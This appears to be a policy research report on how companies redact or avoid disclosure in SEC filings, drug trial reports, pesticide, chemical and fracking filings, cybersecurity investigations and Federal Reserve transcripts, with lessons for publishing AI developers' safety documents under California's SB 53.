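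Investors sometimes treat a redaction as a good sign. In *The Paradox of Innovation Nondisclosure*, Kankanhalli, Kwan and Merkley (2024) found that share prices rose when companies redacted details of the technology in licenses for patents and other intellectual property. They explain this with a model in which redaction distinguishes companies with valuable inventions from the rest. Investors can reasonably infer that a company's inventions are valuable and still be less certain what the company is worth, so its share price can rise while its shares become harder to trade.

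### How researchers tell secrets from bad news

In the two quarters ending in September 2017, Tesla lost $955 million and filed unusually many confidential treatment requests, which produced almost 3,000 redactions. It might have been protecting its suppliers' prices or hiding signs of trouble. Nobody outside the company and the SEC could read the redacted passages, so researchers have had to look for indirect evidence of companies' motives.

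Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su used short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall, to gauge how much bad news a company was hiding. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that short sellers often know much of the same bad news as managers. They measured how heavily traders were betting against each company and removed the part that other factors could explain. The remainder seemed to reflect hidden bad news. It predicted poor returns, and companies with more of it bought back fewer of their own shares and more often had to correct overstated accounts.

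When these bets were high, companies made more confidential treatment requests in the following quarter, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for competition. The relationship was stronger where lawsuits were less likely, where the chief executive had more to gain from a high share price, and where large investors monitored the company less closely. Those conditions affect the temptation to hide bad news, but less obviously the need to keep secrets from rivals.

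Bao and colleagues also found that companies that made requests when short sellers were betting heavily against them later had worse profits and share returns, while those that made requests when short sellers were less pessimistic did better. They conclude that the first group was hiding bad news and the second was protecting secrets.

This is good evidence that both motives are common, but it doesn't show which one explains a given redaction. A failing company may still have a price or a recipe worth protecting, and in Verrecchia's 1983 model, firms withhold information only when they have both a disclosure cost and disappointing news. The success of the second group fits Wagenhofer's model better, which allows firms to withhold very good news as well as bad.

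A more direct method is to look at what kind of information companies redact, which is often clear from the surrounding text. Kankanhalli and colleagues sorted redactions by hand into intellectual property, product, payment and other terms. One company had redacted a list of the patents it was licensing, and another the products in which it could use the technology. Companies with valuable intellectual property in competitive markets redacted technical details more often, as one would expect if they feared imitation.

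If redacted information is immaterial, knowing it should give executives and other insiders no advantage in trading their company's shares. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that insiders traded more after their companies filed redacted contracts than after they filed complete ones. Both buying and selling increased, which suggests that companies were hiding both good and bad news. The researchers also tracked share prices for 253 trading days, about a year, after each filing made from January 2007 to April 2019. When a contract was redacted, prices took longer to reflect what investors would eventually learn.

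Thompson and colleagues argue that the SEC's two original conditions contradicted each other, because a detail that would hurt a company if rivals saw it will usually matter to investors too. In their example, a company redacted the prices and quantities in a supply agreement for aloe vera gel. A competitor could use those figures to make a lower offer, and an investor could use them to estimate sales.

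### When the secret belongs to someone else

Some redactions protect another company. After accounting for suppliers' own reasons for secrecy, Chen, Tian and Yu (2022) found that suppliers redacted more when their major customers had secrets to protect, as shown by heavy research spending, trade secrets or nondisclosure agreements. The effect was concentrated among suppliers with powerful customers, such as industry leaders or companies that could buy from many other suppliers. These suppliers also said less about their operations elsewhere in their reports.

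An AI developer may likewise have promised secrecy to a data supplier or a cloud provider. It might lose that relationship if it published the supplier's name, even if no rival AI company could use the name. That would still be a commercial loss, but a different one from losing a technical lead.

Lenders also have their own reasons to keep loan terms secret. Saavedra studied credit agreements from before the 2019 change, mainly ones that restricted the borrower's capital spending. Almost 73% left out potentially important information, mostly by putting fees in a separate letter that the company did not file. Fewer than 1% mentioned asking the SEC for permission to leave information out.

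Saavedra obtained seven of these letters. The hidden fees averaged an estimated 1.11% of the loan per year, about 40% of the average interest margin in the sample. Seven letters are too few for a precise figure, but fees of that size would matter to an investor.

Saavedra concludes that lenders wanted to stop their other customers from comparing terms and were less worried about rival banks. Borrowers seem to have had a motive too, since agreements were more likely to omit information when the borrower paid an unusually high interest margin or had no credit rating. Publishing the fees would have revealed how risky the lender thought the borrower was.

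Because the fees were in a separate document, the agreements usually had no brackets marking an omission. Similarly, SB 53 requires a developer to justify any passage it removes from its framework, but the developer could avoid this by referring to an internal procedure without including the details. Counting redactions would then understate how much the developer had kept private.

### What changed when the SEC stopped reviewing redactions first

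Companies redacted 23% more often after the 2019 rule, according to SMU Cox's account of research by Thompson and colleagues. The companies most likely to start redacting were profitable, spent heavily on research and filed many contracts. Many may have previously published real secrets because applying to redact them was too much trouble. If so, some of the increase was what the SEC had intended.

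The evidence on the quality of redactions is mixed. Insider trading around redacted contracts increased further after the rule, which suggests that companies were hiding more valuable information. But the delay before share prices reflected that information did not become significantly longer. A comparison of the periods before and after 2019 can also reflect other changes from that time.

China made a similar change in 2016, when it let companies redact filings without prior approval. *To protect or to hide* (2024) reports that managers then became more likely to use redactions to obscure bad news than to protect secrets. Redaction was also associated with poorer company performance and a higher cost of raising money from shareholders. This is more worrying than the American evidence, although investors and regulators may watch Chinese companies more or less closely than American ones.

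Prior review in the United States was imperfect. The SEC usually approved applications, and Saavedra cites research linking its decisions to companies' political connections. But Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu (2020) found that companies with redacted contracts received more SEC letters questioning their filings, and that these letters took longer to resolve. The effect was stronger for letters about proprietary information.

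SEC staff can still demand the full text of a redacted contract, so Jackson went too far in suggesting that they could no longer intervene after 2019. That power gives companies some reason to be careful, even if staff seldom use it. SB 53 leaves redaction to developers without an equivalent procedure, so the 23% increase in redaction under the SEC's rule may understate how freely developers will redact.

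### Whether other disclosures make up for redactions

Companies that redact often disclose more in other ways. *Disclosure Substitution* (Heinle, Samuels and Taylor, 2023) models a manager who can withhold details from a required document and choose whether to publish a summary figure, such as an earnings forecast. Disclosing the details and disclosing the summary have separate costs, so a manager who withholds the details has more reason to publish the summary.

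Their evidence fits this prediction. Companies issued forecasts in 50% of the years in which they filed no redacted contracts and 72% of the years in which they filed four or more. Much of this gap reflects differences between companies. When the researchers compared years with and without redactions at the same company, the difference was about three percentage points.

Investors can use a company's forecast to estimate the combined effect of its contracts, but not to judge whether it paid too much for its planes. Similarly, if an AI developer blacked out how it tested a safeguard and added a longer statement that the remaining risk is low, readers could not check that conclusion.

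A redaction can also reveal something to competitors. Chen (2020), in *Externalities of Nondisclosure*, found that companies changed their investment when a competitor redacted a contract. They could tell from the redaction that the competitor had something worth hiding. A developer that marks a redaction in a section on training methods might draw attention in the same way, although rivals would still learn much less than from the full passage.

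### How redaction shifts the cost of publishing

The right to redact makes publication cheaper for companies, as supporters of the low-cost view expect. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million if rivals read a passage, but $2 million if it blacked the passage out, because investors and customers would become wary. The developer would redact, and the cost of the publication rule would fall from $10 million to $2 million. But readers would lose the passage, and a study of the developer's profits would not count that loss.

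If the passage contains an embarrassing test result that rivals could not use, redacting it does not protect the developer from competition. The developer gains only if readers react less badly to the gap than they would to the result. Investors in listed companies can demand a lower share price when they see gaps. Most leading AI developers raise money privately, and their investors can ask to read the missing text in confidence. The distrust would then come mainly from customers, outside researchers and the public, who have fewer ways to penalize the developer. AI developers may therefore redact more readily than listed companies.

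Readers also distrust developers with real secrets, because they cannot tell those developers' redactions from ones that hide bad news. If an official read the full text and rejected weak claims of secrecy, the remaining redactions would be more believable. A developer that redacts honestly therefore has a commercial reason to want this review.

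## Safety files that regulators publish: medicines, pesticides, chemicals and fracking

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new drugs for the EU. Companies applying for approval send it long reports on their clinical trials, and before publishing a report, EMA staff decide which passages the company may black out. American regulators have also released, or tried to release, company files on pesticides, industrial chemicals and fracking fluids. These cases are the closest precedents for publishing AI documents that developers first wrote for a regulator.

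### Clinical reports on medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) became more open about clinical trial data after complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Following the Ombudsman's decisions, including one in November 2010, EMA said it did not consider trial data commercially confidential, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of Pre-Clinical and Clinical Trial Data in the EU*. In 2014 it adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes trial reports without waiting for requests.

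EMA's *Clinical data publication* describes a policy of publishing the company's analysis of the clinical evidence, a factual summary, and a report on each study with its protocol and statistical methods. The policy also covers applications that companies later withdrew. It leaves out the parts of an application that are not clinical data, such as the main account of how the company makes the drug, which a rival manufacturer would probably want most.

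A company can black out information that is not public and whose release may undermine its legitimate economic interests. It justifies each proposed redaction to EMA in writing, and EMA accepts or rejects it. The company then has seven days to agree in writing and apply EMA's decision, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. Companies must also anonymize patients' personal data, which EMA counts separately.

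EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives figures for the first year:

| | Published | With a proposed commercial redaction | With an accepted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Pages | 1,308,244 | Not reported | 134 (0.01%) |

Companies proposed 454 redactions, and EMA accepted 24% of them. It most often rejected a proposal because the company had not justified it well enough. The next most common reason was that the information was already public, which suggests that many companies had not checked whether it was.

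Most of the 109 redactions EMA accepted covered information a competitor could use. Thirty-four hid the amounts of inactive ingredients in a product, 24 hid details of laboratory methods, and 18 hid plans for future development. Few hid anything that would merely embarrass the company, though five hid how much it had paid trial volunteers.

Companies had proposed commercial redactions in only about 4% of the documents, so the 0.01% figure does not mean that EMA's reviewers rejected redactions across a million pages. Twelve of the 54 applications were for generic drugs and presumably contained fewer secrets. Companies can also leave secrets out of their reports, which a senior official at the drug company Janssen recommended as the safest approach, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*.

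Competitors read the reports. EMA surveyed 131 users of its website in 2017, and 62% worked in or for the drug industry. Some said they wanted to see how other companies developed products and wrote reports, or to keep track of competitors. The industry also made most of the 732 requests for EMA documents in 2025, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. But neither source shows that these readers gained anything at the expense of the company whose report they read. Many of them were preparing their own redactions and wanted to see what other companies had been allowed to redact.

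The industry federation EFPIA suggested that EMA review commercial redactions only when someone requested the document. That would have saved work for both sides but left most of the companies' claims unchecked. EU judges have required companies to show more than a general fear of competitors. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld EMA's decision to release a trial report that someone had requested, because the company had not shown which passages would harm it and how. The American judge who refused to block California's training data law made a similar criticism of xAI.

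Preparing the files for publication was difficult even though the documents already existed. Fourteen of the first 54 packages failed EMA's initial check, most often because the company had named its files incorrectly. Nineteen final packages needed correction, most often because of mistakes in hiding personal data. In the first year of publication, EMA also missed its target of publishing within 60 days of a drug's approval, which it blamed on limited resources.

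In 2018, EMA began cutting back publication to prepare for its move from London to Amsterdam after Brexit. It later suspended the policy for everything except COVID-19 medicines. EMA resumed publication for medicines with new active substances that its expert committee assessed from September 2023 onward, and planned a further expansion from April 2025. In 2025 it published 5,370 documents from 92 applications. Under the relaunched policy, companies may not black out whole paragraphs or pages, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data*.

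EMA attributed the interruption to its own workload, not to harm suffered by drug companies. An AI regulator could have the same problem. Frontier developers produce far fewer documents than the drug industry, but a reviewer would need to understand AI research well enough to tell a valuable method from a routine one.

### Pesticide studies and the promise of secrecy

To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and file studies of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto sued after Congress changed the law in 1978. The amended law let EPA release these studies even if they contained trade secrets. It also let EPA rely on one company's studies when assessing a competitor's application, usually in return for payment by the competitor.

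The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* depended on the law in force when Monsanto filed each study. Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law did not address disclosure. A separate law made it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but the Court did not consider this a promise that the government would never authorize their release. Monsanto therefore had no reasonable expectation that studies filed before that date would stay secret, so publishing them would not take its property.

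From that date until September 30, 1978, companies could mark material as a trade secret, and the law promised to protect it. Publishing studies from this period could be a taking. Even then, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not get a court to stop EPA from publishing. For studies filed after September 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court again found no taking, because Monsanto knew the new rules when it filed.

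Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in part at the U.S. Supreme Court over the oldest studies. She objected that the majority had never settled whether companies knew at the time how officials were using their data.

The ruling also distinguishes competitive harm from sales lost to bad news about a product. A company may have lost a trade secret if rivals use its studies to register their own products more easily or to improve their technology. But if customers stop buying a pesticide because the studies reveal harmful side effects, the company cannot claim the lost sales as the taking of a trade secret, since the loss comes from the product being worth less to customers. By this reasoning, an AI developer could not demand compensation for sales it lost because a published test result frightened its customers.

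The date of filing could matter as much for AI developers as it did for Monsanto. If California later decided to publish the confidential summaries it already receives on internal use of models, developers could argue that the summaries' exemption from public-records requests was a promise of confidentiality, like the one in the 1972 pesticide law. California could answer that the exemption only stopped the public from getting the documents through records requests. It isn't clear who would win, but the state could avoid most of the argument by applying a new publication rule only to future filings.

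Future filings would still carry some risk. The Court treated Monsanto's later submissions as a voluntary exchange of data for permission to sell a pesticide. California does not license AI models, so it gives developers nothing so obvious in return. Hattingh suggests that states could offer a benefit in exchange for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits. The American Constitution does not apply to EU Model Reports, but EU law also protects confidential business information, and developers wrote those reports with that protection in mind.

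The pesticide case is less useful for estimating how much AI developers would lose. Monsanto's studies were valuable partly because a competitor could use them to register its own product without repeating expensive research, but a company that reads OpenAI's risk report still has to assess its own model. The 1978 law also limited what rivals could learn. It generally kept manufacturing processes secret and stopped the EPA from giving the studies to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

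### Confidentiality claims for chemicals

Makers of industrial chemicals also file information with EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), and they can claim that parts of it are confidential, sometimes including the name of the chemical. Congress tightened the rules in June 2016. EPA now has 90 days to review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. Companies must justify the claims that EPA reviews.

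At first, EPA approved most claims. Its figures up to June 2019, reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, cover 572 cases. EPA approved every claim in 523 of them and rejected every claim in 15, including ten that companies could still appeal.

Denison, a scientist at the environmental group EDF, complained in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* that EPA took three and a half years after the reform to publish its first detailed list of decisions on confidentiality claims. Denison found that EPA had given the same stock explanation for 608 of the 667 decisions. Unless a claim concerned a chemical's name, readers could not tell what sort of information EPA had agreed to hide.

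By April 2025 the results looked very different. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* reports 10,693 final decisions. EPA approved 61% in full, denied 28% in full, and approved part and denied part of the remaining 11%. Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases.

In about four cases in ten, companies had claimed more secrecy than EPA thought the law allowed. That is the best official evidence of overclaiming here, but some of the companies may still have been honest. EPA may deny a claim because the company justified it badly, even if a competitor could have used the information.

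The change since 2019 is also hard to interpret. In August 2021, EPA started counting most submissions about several chemicals as several cases, so one company's poor paperwork could produce many denials. The figures also don't show whether companies now make fewer claims than before the reform. EPA has clearly not kept to its 90-day limit for reviews, but the size of the backlog is uncertain. It lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but its categories add up to more than its stated total of 25,027.

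When EPA lets a company hide a chemical's name, it publishes a generic name and assigns the chemical a unique identifier. Both features would be easy to copy. An AI developer could give a secret safety test a fixed label, so that readers could see whether the developer had used the same test on its next model.

The other is an expiry date. The first confidentiality claims made under the 2016 rules were due to lapse in June and July 2026 unless companies asked for an extension at least 30 days beforehand, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases List of Expiring CBI Claims Under TSCA* (2026). A ten-year term would be far too long for AI, but redactions under California's SB 53 have no expiry date, so a developer never has to reconsider whether a passage is still worth hiding.

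None of these figures show whether competitors profited from the claims that EPA denied. Knowing a chemical's name could help a company a lot in copying a product, but it would help very little if the difficult part is making the product cheaply.

### Fracking recipes and false trade secrets

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground to crack rock and release oil or gas. People living nearby worried about what was in the fluid, and by 2015, 18 American states required companies to disclose it. Operators have to list the ingredients, their concentrations and the suppliers for each well. This list is much closer to a recipe than anything in a typical clinical report.

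Fracking operators may withhold an ingredient's name as a trade secret, though most states still require them to report how much they used. They have withheld about 16% of entries (Jiang, *Comply or Explain*, 2024). In 2014, Wyoming's Supreme Court said that drillers and state regulators had to show why they were withholding chemicals' names (SEJ, *Wyoming Supreme Court Doubts 'Trade Secret' Loophole on Fracking Disclosure*, 2014).

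Jiang looked for false trade-secret claims by comparing wells near water-quality monitors with wells farther away, because an operator with a real secret has the same reason to hide it from competitors whether or not anybody is testing the local water. Jiang also separated operators likely to have valuable recipes from less innovative ones.

Less innovative operators with publicly traded shares withheld about six percentage points less near a monitor, a drop equal to 37% of the average rate. They also tended to withhold more after local residents had sued them. Innovative operators showed no consistent response to monitors. This suggests that some companies claimed trade secrecy to avoid legal exposure or bad publicity, while those with real secrets used the exemption more or less as intended. The comparison can't identify which claims were false.

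Public pressure also affects how much companies hide. *Environmental Transparency and Value Appropriation from Innovation*, which covers more than 170,000 wells, reports that trade-secret rates were 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in local support for environmental regulation. The drop was larger among companies that controlled rock particularly suited to their own recipes, because competitors without the same rock would gain little from those recipes.

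### Whether operators copied each other

Pennsylvania provides an unusually good test of the effect of publishing ingredients, separate from the effect of reporting them to a regulator. From February 2011, fracking operators had to report the ingredients of their fluids to the state regulator, but the reports were hard for competitors to get. Competitors could book a visit weeks in advance and read about 25 documents a day, or pay for a database that was sometimes more than 18 months behind. In April 2012 the state required operators to disclose the ingredients on FracFocus, a free public website. Competitors could already see how much gas each well produced, so they could now easily compare each well's ingredients with its output.

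Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Viewing?*, collected lists of the fracking fluid ingredients used in 4,862 wells, including some from old reports that research assistants typed up. They knew when each list went online, so they could tell which ones an operator could have read before fracking its next well.

Each pair of wells received a similarity score from 0 (no ingredients in common) to 1 (indistinguishable fluids). The 4,862 wells formed 11.8 million pairs. Pairs with different operators scored about 0.2 lower than pairs with the same operator. When the earlier well's recipe was visible, this gap shrank by only 0.009 to 0.013, or about 5% to 7%.

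Even this small convergence depends on how one measures it. In a later test, Fetter and colleagues looked only at pairs of wells with different operators and known contractors, the specialist firms that help carry out the fracking. In those pairs, visible recipes were associated with slightly lower similarity, by about 0.012. Sharing a contractor raised similarity by 0.101, many times the effect of visibility in either test, so contractors evidently carried recipes between companies.

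The results on gas production are stronger. Fetter and colleagues measured how closely each well's recipe resembled those of the most productive operators, with separate measures for visible and hidden recipes. A 10% increase in resemblance to visible recipes corresponded to roughly 0.7% more gas per foot of well. Resemblance to hidden recipes made no detectable difference.

For an otherwise average well drilled by the operator Hunt in northeastern Pennsylvania, predicted output in the first six months was 403,000 cubic feet per foot at the lower quartile of resemblance and 520,000 at the upper quartile.

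Fetter and colleagues suggest that an identical fluid worked better when its recipe had been published because the public form also gave the well's location, from which readers could tell what kind of rock the fluid had worked in. They report that copying helped only when the recipe was visible and came from the same region, although their 2021 draft omits the table with those estimates. They do not claim to have proved that disclosure caused the higher output.

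The more worrying finding is that companies experimented less after public disclosure began. Fetter and colleagues called a well experimental if its fluid did not fit any cluster of recipes among the previous 1,000 wells. The share of experimental wells fell from 6.6% before disclosure to 3.8% afterward. Among the most productive quarter of operators, it fell from 10.3% to 3.5%. By the study's measure, other companies followed this group's experiments about ten times as often as before. These operators may have experimented less because competitors would copy their recipes.

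But the "before" period in this comparison is only seven months long, and the most productive operators ran just 11 experiments in it. The least productive operators cut back on experiments even more sharply, from 7.4% of wells to 1%. Nobody had copied their experiments in either period, so imitation can't have deterred them. Perhaps they found it cheaper to copy others, or the whole industry was settling on a few recipes that worked.

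Even if disclosure reduced experiments, the public also benefited. Fetter and colleagues cite earlier work by Fetter that found operators used fewer toxic chemicals after similar laws. Fetter and colleagues do not estimate whether that and the spread of better recipes were worth the lost innovation.

### Does review help, and do rivals copy?

| Files | Who decides what to withhold | How much they withhold | Evidence on rivals |
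|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reports | EMA, before publication | Commercial redactions on 0.01% of pages in the first year | Drug companies read them, but nobody has shown a gain |
| Pesticide studies | EPA, within limits set by Congress | No figure | Rivals could use the studies to register their own products |
| Chemical filings | The company claims secrecy and EPA reviews the claim | EPA upheld all claims in 61% of decided cases | No measurement |
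| Fracking fluids | The operator, under rules that vary by state | About 16% of ingredient entries | Some signs of copying |

The 0.01% and 16% figures measure different things, so they don't show that EMA's review makes companies over a thousand times more open. The first is a share of pages in reports that contain little about manufacturing, and the second is a share of the ingredients in fracking fluid. A fracking company that withholds one chemical in six might also have very little to withhold from a clinical trial report.

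Comparing claims before and after review is fairer, and it suggests that reviewers remove many weak ones. EMA rejected 76% of proposed redactions, and EPA eventually rejected at least part of the claims in 39% of cases. Companies that expect to bargain may ask for more than they need, which would make reviewers look stricter than they are. But two findings that don't depend on bargaining also suggest that review removes weak claims. Jiang's study found that the effect of water monitors was stronger in states with more rigorous procedures for claiming trade secrets, and redactions rose after the SEC stopped reviewing contracts in advance.

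A right to review is not enough, though. EPA approved 91% of early cases, but later issued thousands of denials under the same law. If California gave an official the power to examine AI redactions but no technical staff, the official might approve nearly all of them. Stricter review could also encourage developers to follow the Janssen official's advice and write less down, so readers might not learn more even if there were fewer redactions.

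There is less evidence that rivals mainly copy recipes. Fracking is the only one of the four cases where researchers have looked for copying in detail, and their results are mixed. Medicines aren't a clean comparison, because the EMA leaves out most manufacturing information and lets companies redact much of the rest. Its reports may be harmless to publish partly because they omit most of the recipe.

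Still, the fracking study suggests what information a competitor needs. Operators seem to have gained from a list of the ingredients used in a well when they also knew how much gas the well had produced and in what kind of rock. An AI risk report would be comparably useful to a competitor if it described a training method, how much the method improved the model and what kind of model it was.

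## Late reporting and thinner records outside AI

Regulators can check a company's redactions only if the company wrote something to redact. A company that expects unwelcome readers can also avoid or delay disclosure in ways that a count of redactions would miss, such as discussing a problem aloud instead of recording it, reporting after the deadline, or staying small enough that the reporting rule doesn't apply.

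The evidence on these responses is uneven. The US Federal Reserve provides a natural experiment on how people speak when they expect their words to be published, but most of what researchers know about companies avoiding written reports comes from interviews with the lawyers and investigators involved.

### Lawyers who advise against a written report

An American company that suspects a cyberattack often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires a security firm to investigate. This can keep the firm's findings out of a later lawsuit, because US law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and documents prepared for expected litigation (work-product immunity).

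The protection is unreliable. In 2019, hackers stole personal data on 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The bank's law firm directed an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, whose report explained which defenses had failed and how to fix them. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the people suing it. The court thought the bank had wanted the report mainly for business reasons, partly because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant and had shared the findings with technical staff and managers.

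*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers have responded to this uncertainty, based on 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that investigators wrote reports in 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% after it. A forensic investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time.

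The lawyers worried mainly about people who might sue, not about competitors. If an investigator recommended nine improvements, the company made three, and a second attack succeeded because of one it skipped, a written list would help prove that the company had ignored a warning. Several lawyers therefore kept recommendations out of reports. When they allowed a report, they often edited it heavily. One former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

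Lawyers were more willing to allow a report if the company's security had been good. One explained that findings can be "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". Companies may therefore keep poorer records of the incidents they could learn the most from.

Investigators said the lack of a written report makes learning harder in several ways. A list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is not useful when read aloud, and the person who hears the advice may leave the company before carrying it out. Technical staff also lose a document they could use to persuade executives to pay for better security. Some lawyers wrote their own summaries for clients, but investigators complained that these often contained mistakes. Insurers and regulators also learn less, because lawyers often refuse to give them anything in writing.

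Several lawyers replied that spoken advice was enough, though others disagreed. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it. They also did not measure whether companies without written reports suffered more attacks later. Some of the lawyers may have exaggerated the need for secrecy, because secrecy helps them stay in charge of investigations. But they had little reason to invent a practice that makes their clients look less careful, and the investigators independently described the same practice.

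The effect was milder for security assessments that companies commissioned before any attack. Lawyers knew they could rarely keep these assessments out of court, and some removed dramatic language or asked for no final version. Most interviewees still thought companies would keep commissioning them, because the benefit of preventing an attack outweighed the added legal risk.

An AI developer's assessment of a new model resembles a security assessment, because the developer needs the results to decide whether to release the model. The developer's account of why a safeguard failed is closer to a breach report. Legal exposure is therefore more likely to reduce the detail in incident post-mortems than in routine test results.

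### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said once they expected the public to read it.

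The Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) reports evidence that members did become less willing to voice disagreement. The working-paper version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports this for members' views on both current interest rates and the likely direction of future policy.

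Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give simple counts from the same data:

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Dissents voiced in discussion | 48 | 27 |
| Of these, by governors in Washington | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |

Dissenting votes also fell, which makes it less clear that the transcripts caused the fall in voiced dissent. The committee already published its votes before 1993, so the transcripts did not make them more visible, yet dissenting votes fell by 63% while voiced dissents fell by 44%. Members may have agreed more often in the later period. Swank and colleagues argue that policy had not become easier, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one, but frequent changes can also be uncontroversial.

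Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to separate the effect of publication from other changes. They reasoned that publication should affect newer members more than colleagues with long careers at the Fed, because newer members had more reputation to gain or lose, while changes in the economy would affect everyone in the same meeting. They used software to sort the transcripts by topic and compared newer and longer-serving members in the four years before and after the change.

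Each meeting had a prepared discussion of the economy followed by a more spontaneous debate about policy. In the prepared discussion, newer members began to cover a wider range of topics and cite more numbers. Their use of numbers rose more than that of colleagues with 20 more years of Fed experience, by a difference equal to 48% of the earlier average. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newer members were preparing more thoroughly.

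In the policy debate, newer members became more cautious. On the same scale, the number of separate statements they made fell by 34% and the number of questions they asked fell by 52%. They also covered fewer topics and used language that the researchers' model associated with agreement. When the researchers repeated the test with a made-up rule change in 1990, they found almost none of these effects, so the changes probably did not continue an earlier trend.

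The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found signs of conformity, but Hansen and colleagues also looked for signs of preparation. When they applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, newer members appeared to dissent less, but the result was not statistically significant. The evidence that members spoke differently is stronger than the evidence that they suppressed disagreement.

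Hansen and colleagues suspect that the benefit from preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. After 1993, the topics newer members raised better predicted what other members, including Greenspan, discussed later, which suggests that the newer members' contributions had become more informative. This pattern does not show that the committee made better decisions, and a colleague could take up a safe, well-researched point while a more important doubt went unmentioned.

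The debate may also have moved out of the committee's meetings. Swank and colleagues argue that experts who want to look competent will settle their differences at an informal "pre-meeting" and then present a united front. They cite Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who described a Board meeting held the day before the committee met as a more genuine exchange of ideas. The presidents of the regional Reserve Banks did not attend. Meyer joined after the change, so we cannot tell from his account whether publication caused these pre-meetings. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked only at the regional presidents, which suggests that pre-meetings in Washington do not explain their results.

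The Bank of England later made private discussion an official part of its monetary policy meetings. It had been recording the meetings and deleting the tapes once the minutes were published. In a 2014 review for the Bank, Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, recommended treating the two days of each meeting differently. The first day, when members explore the evidence, would be neither recorded nor transcribed, according to LSE's *Warsh review*, a London School of Economics blog post. Warsh thought publishing transcripts of that day would damage the discussion. According to LSE, the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of its decision-making meetings eight years after they take place.

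Meade has suggested that Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, might propose something similar there. In Hays's interview *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Meade says that after the Fed began releasing transcripts, members spoke for longer, used prepared remarks, and interrupted each other less. But Meade is not sure this means they stopped debating, and doubts that the Fed's current meetings need fixing.

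The Fed committee has to meet and vote, and its staff record what members say. An AI developer can more easily keep a difficult conversation off the record, and it publishes its reports when it releases a model, rather than five years later as the Fed does with its transcripts. Both differences could make people at AI companies more cautious than central bankers. But a formal risk report, like the Fed's prepared discussion, may improve when its writers expect outsiders to check it.

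### Late trial results and companies that stay small

Sponsors of many clinical trials in the United States must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within a year of completing the trial. This system relies on sponsors to post the results themselves, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes reports that companies have already filed.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. Companies were more likely to meet the deadline than universities and other sponsors outside industry and the federal government. Sponsors that ran many trials were also more likely to meet it than those that ran few.

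If fear of competitors were the main reason for delay, companies should have done worse than universities, but they didn't. The delays more likely came from a lack of staff, experience or concern about the rule. Commercial motives could still matter in particular cases, since a company could delay the few results that would help a rival most.

Weak enforcement probably contributed. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but regulators had imposed none when DeVito and colleagues did their study, and compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018. The Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021. Sponsors risked little by reporting late, so the low compliance rate is weak evidence of how harmful they thought publication would be.

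Sponsors have to register these trials, so outsiders such as DeVito and colleagues could list every trial whose results were overdue. Nobody could make such a list for AI safety tests unless developers announced the tests before running them.

Some companies avoid a disclosure rule altogether. Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, studied the size limits that let smaller European companies publish less. They found signs that some companies were keeping themselves below the limits. If companies ignored the limits, about as many should fall just below each one as just above it.

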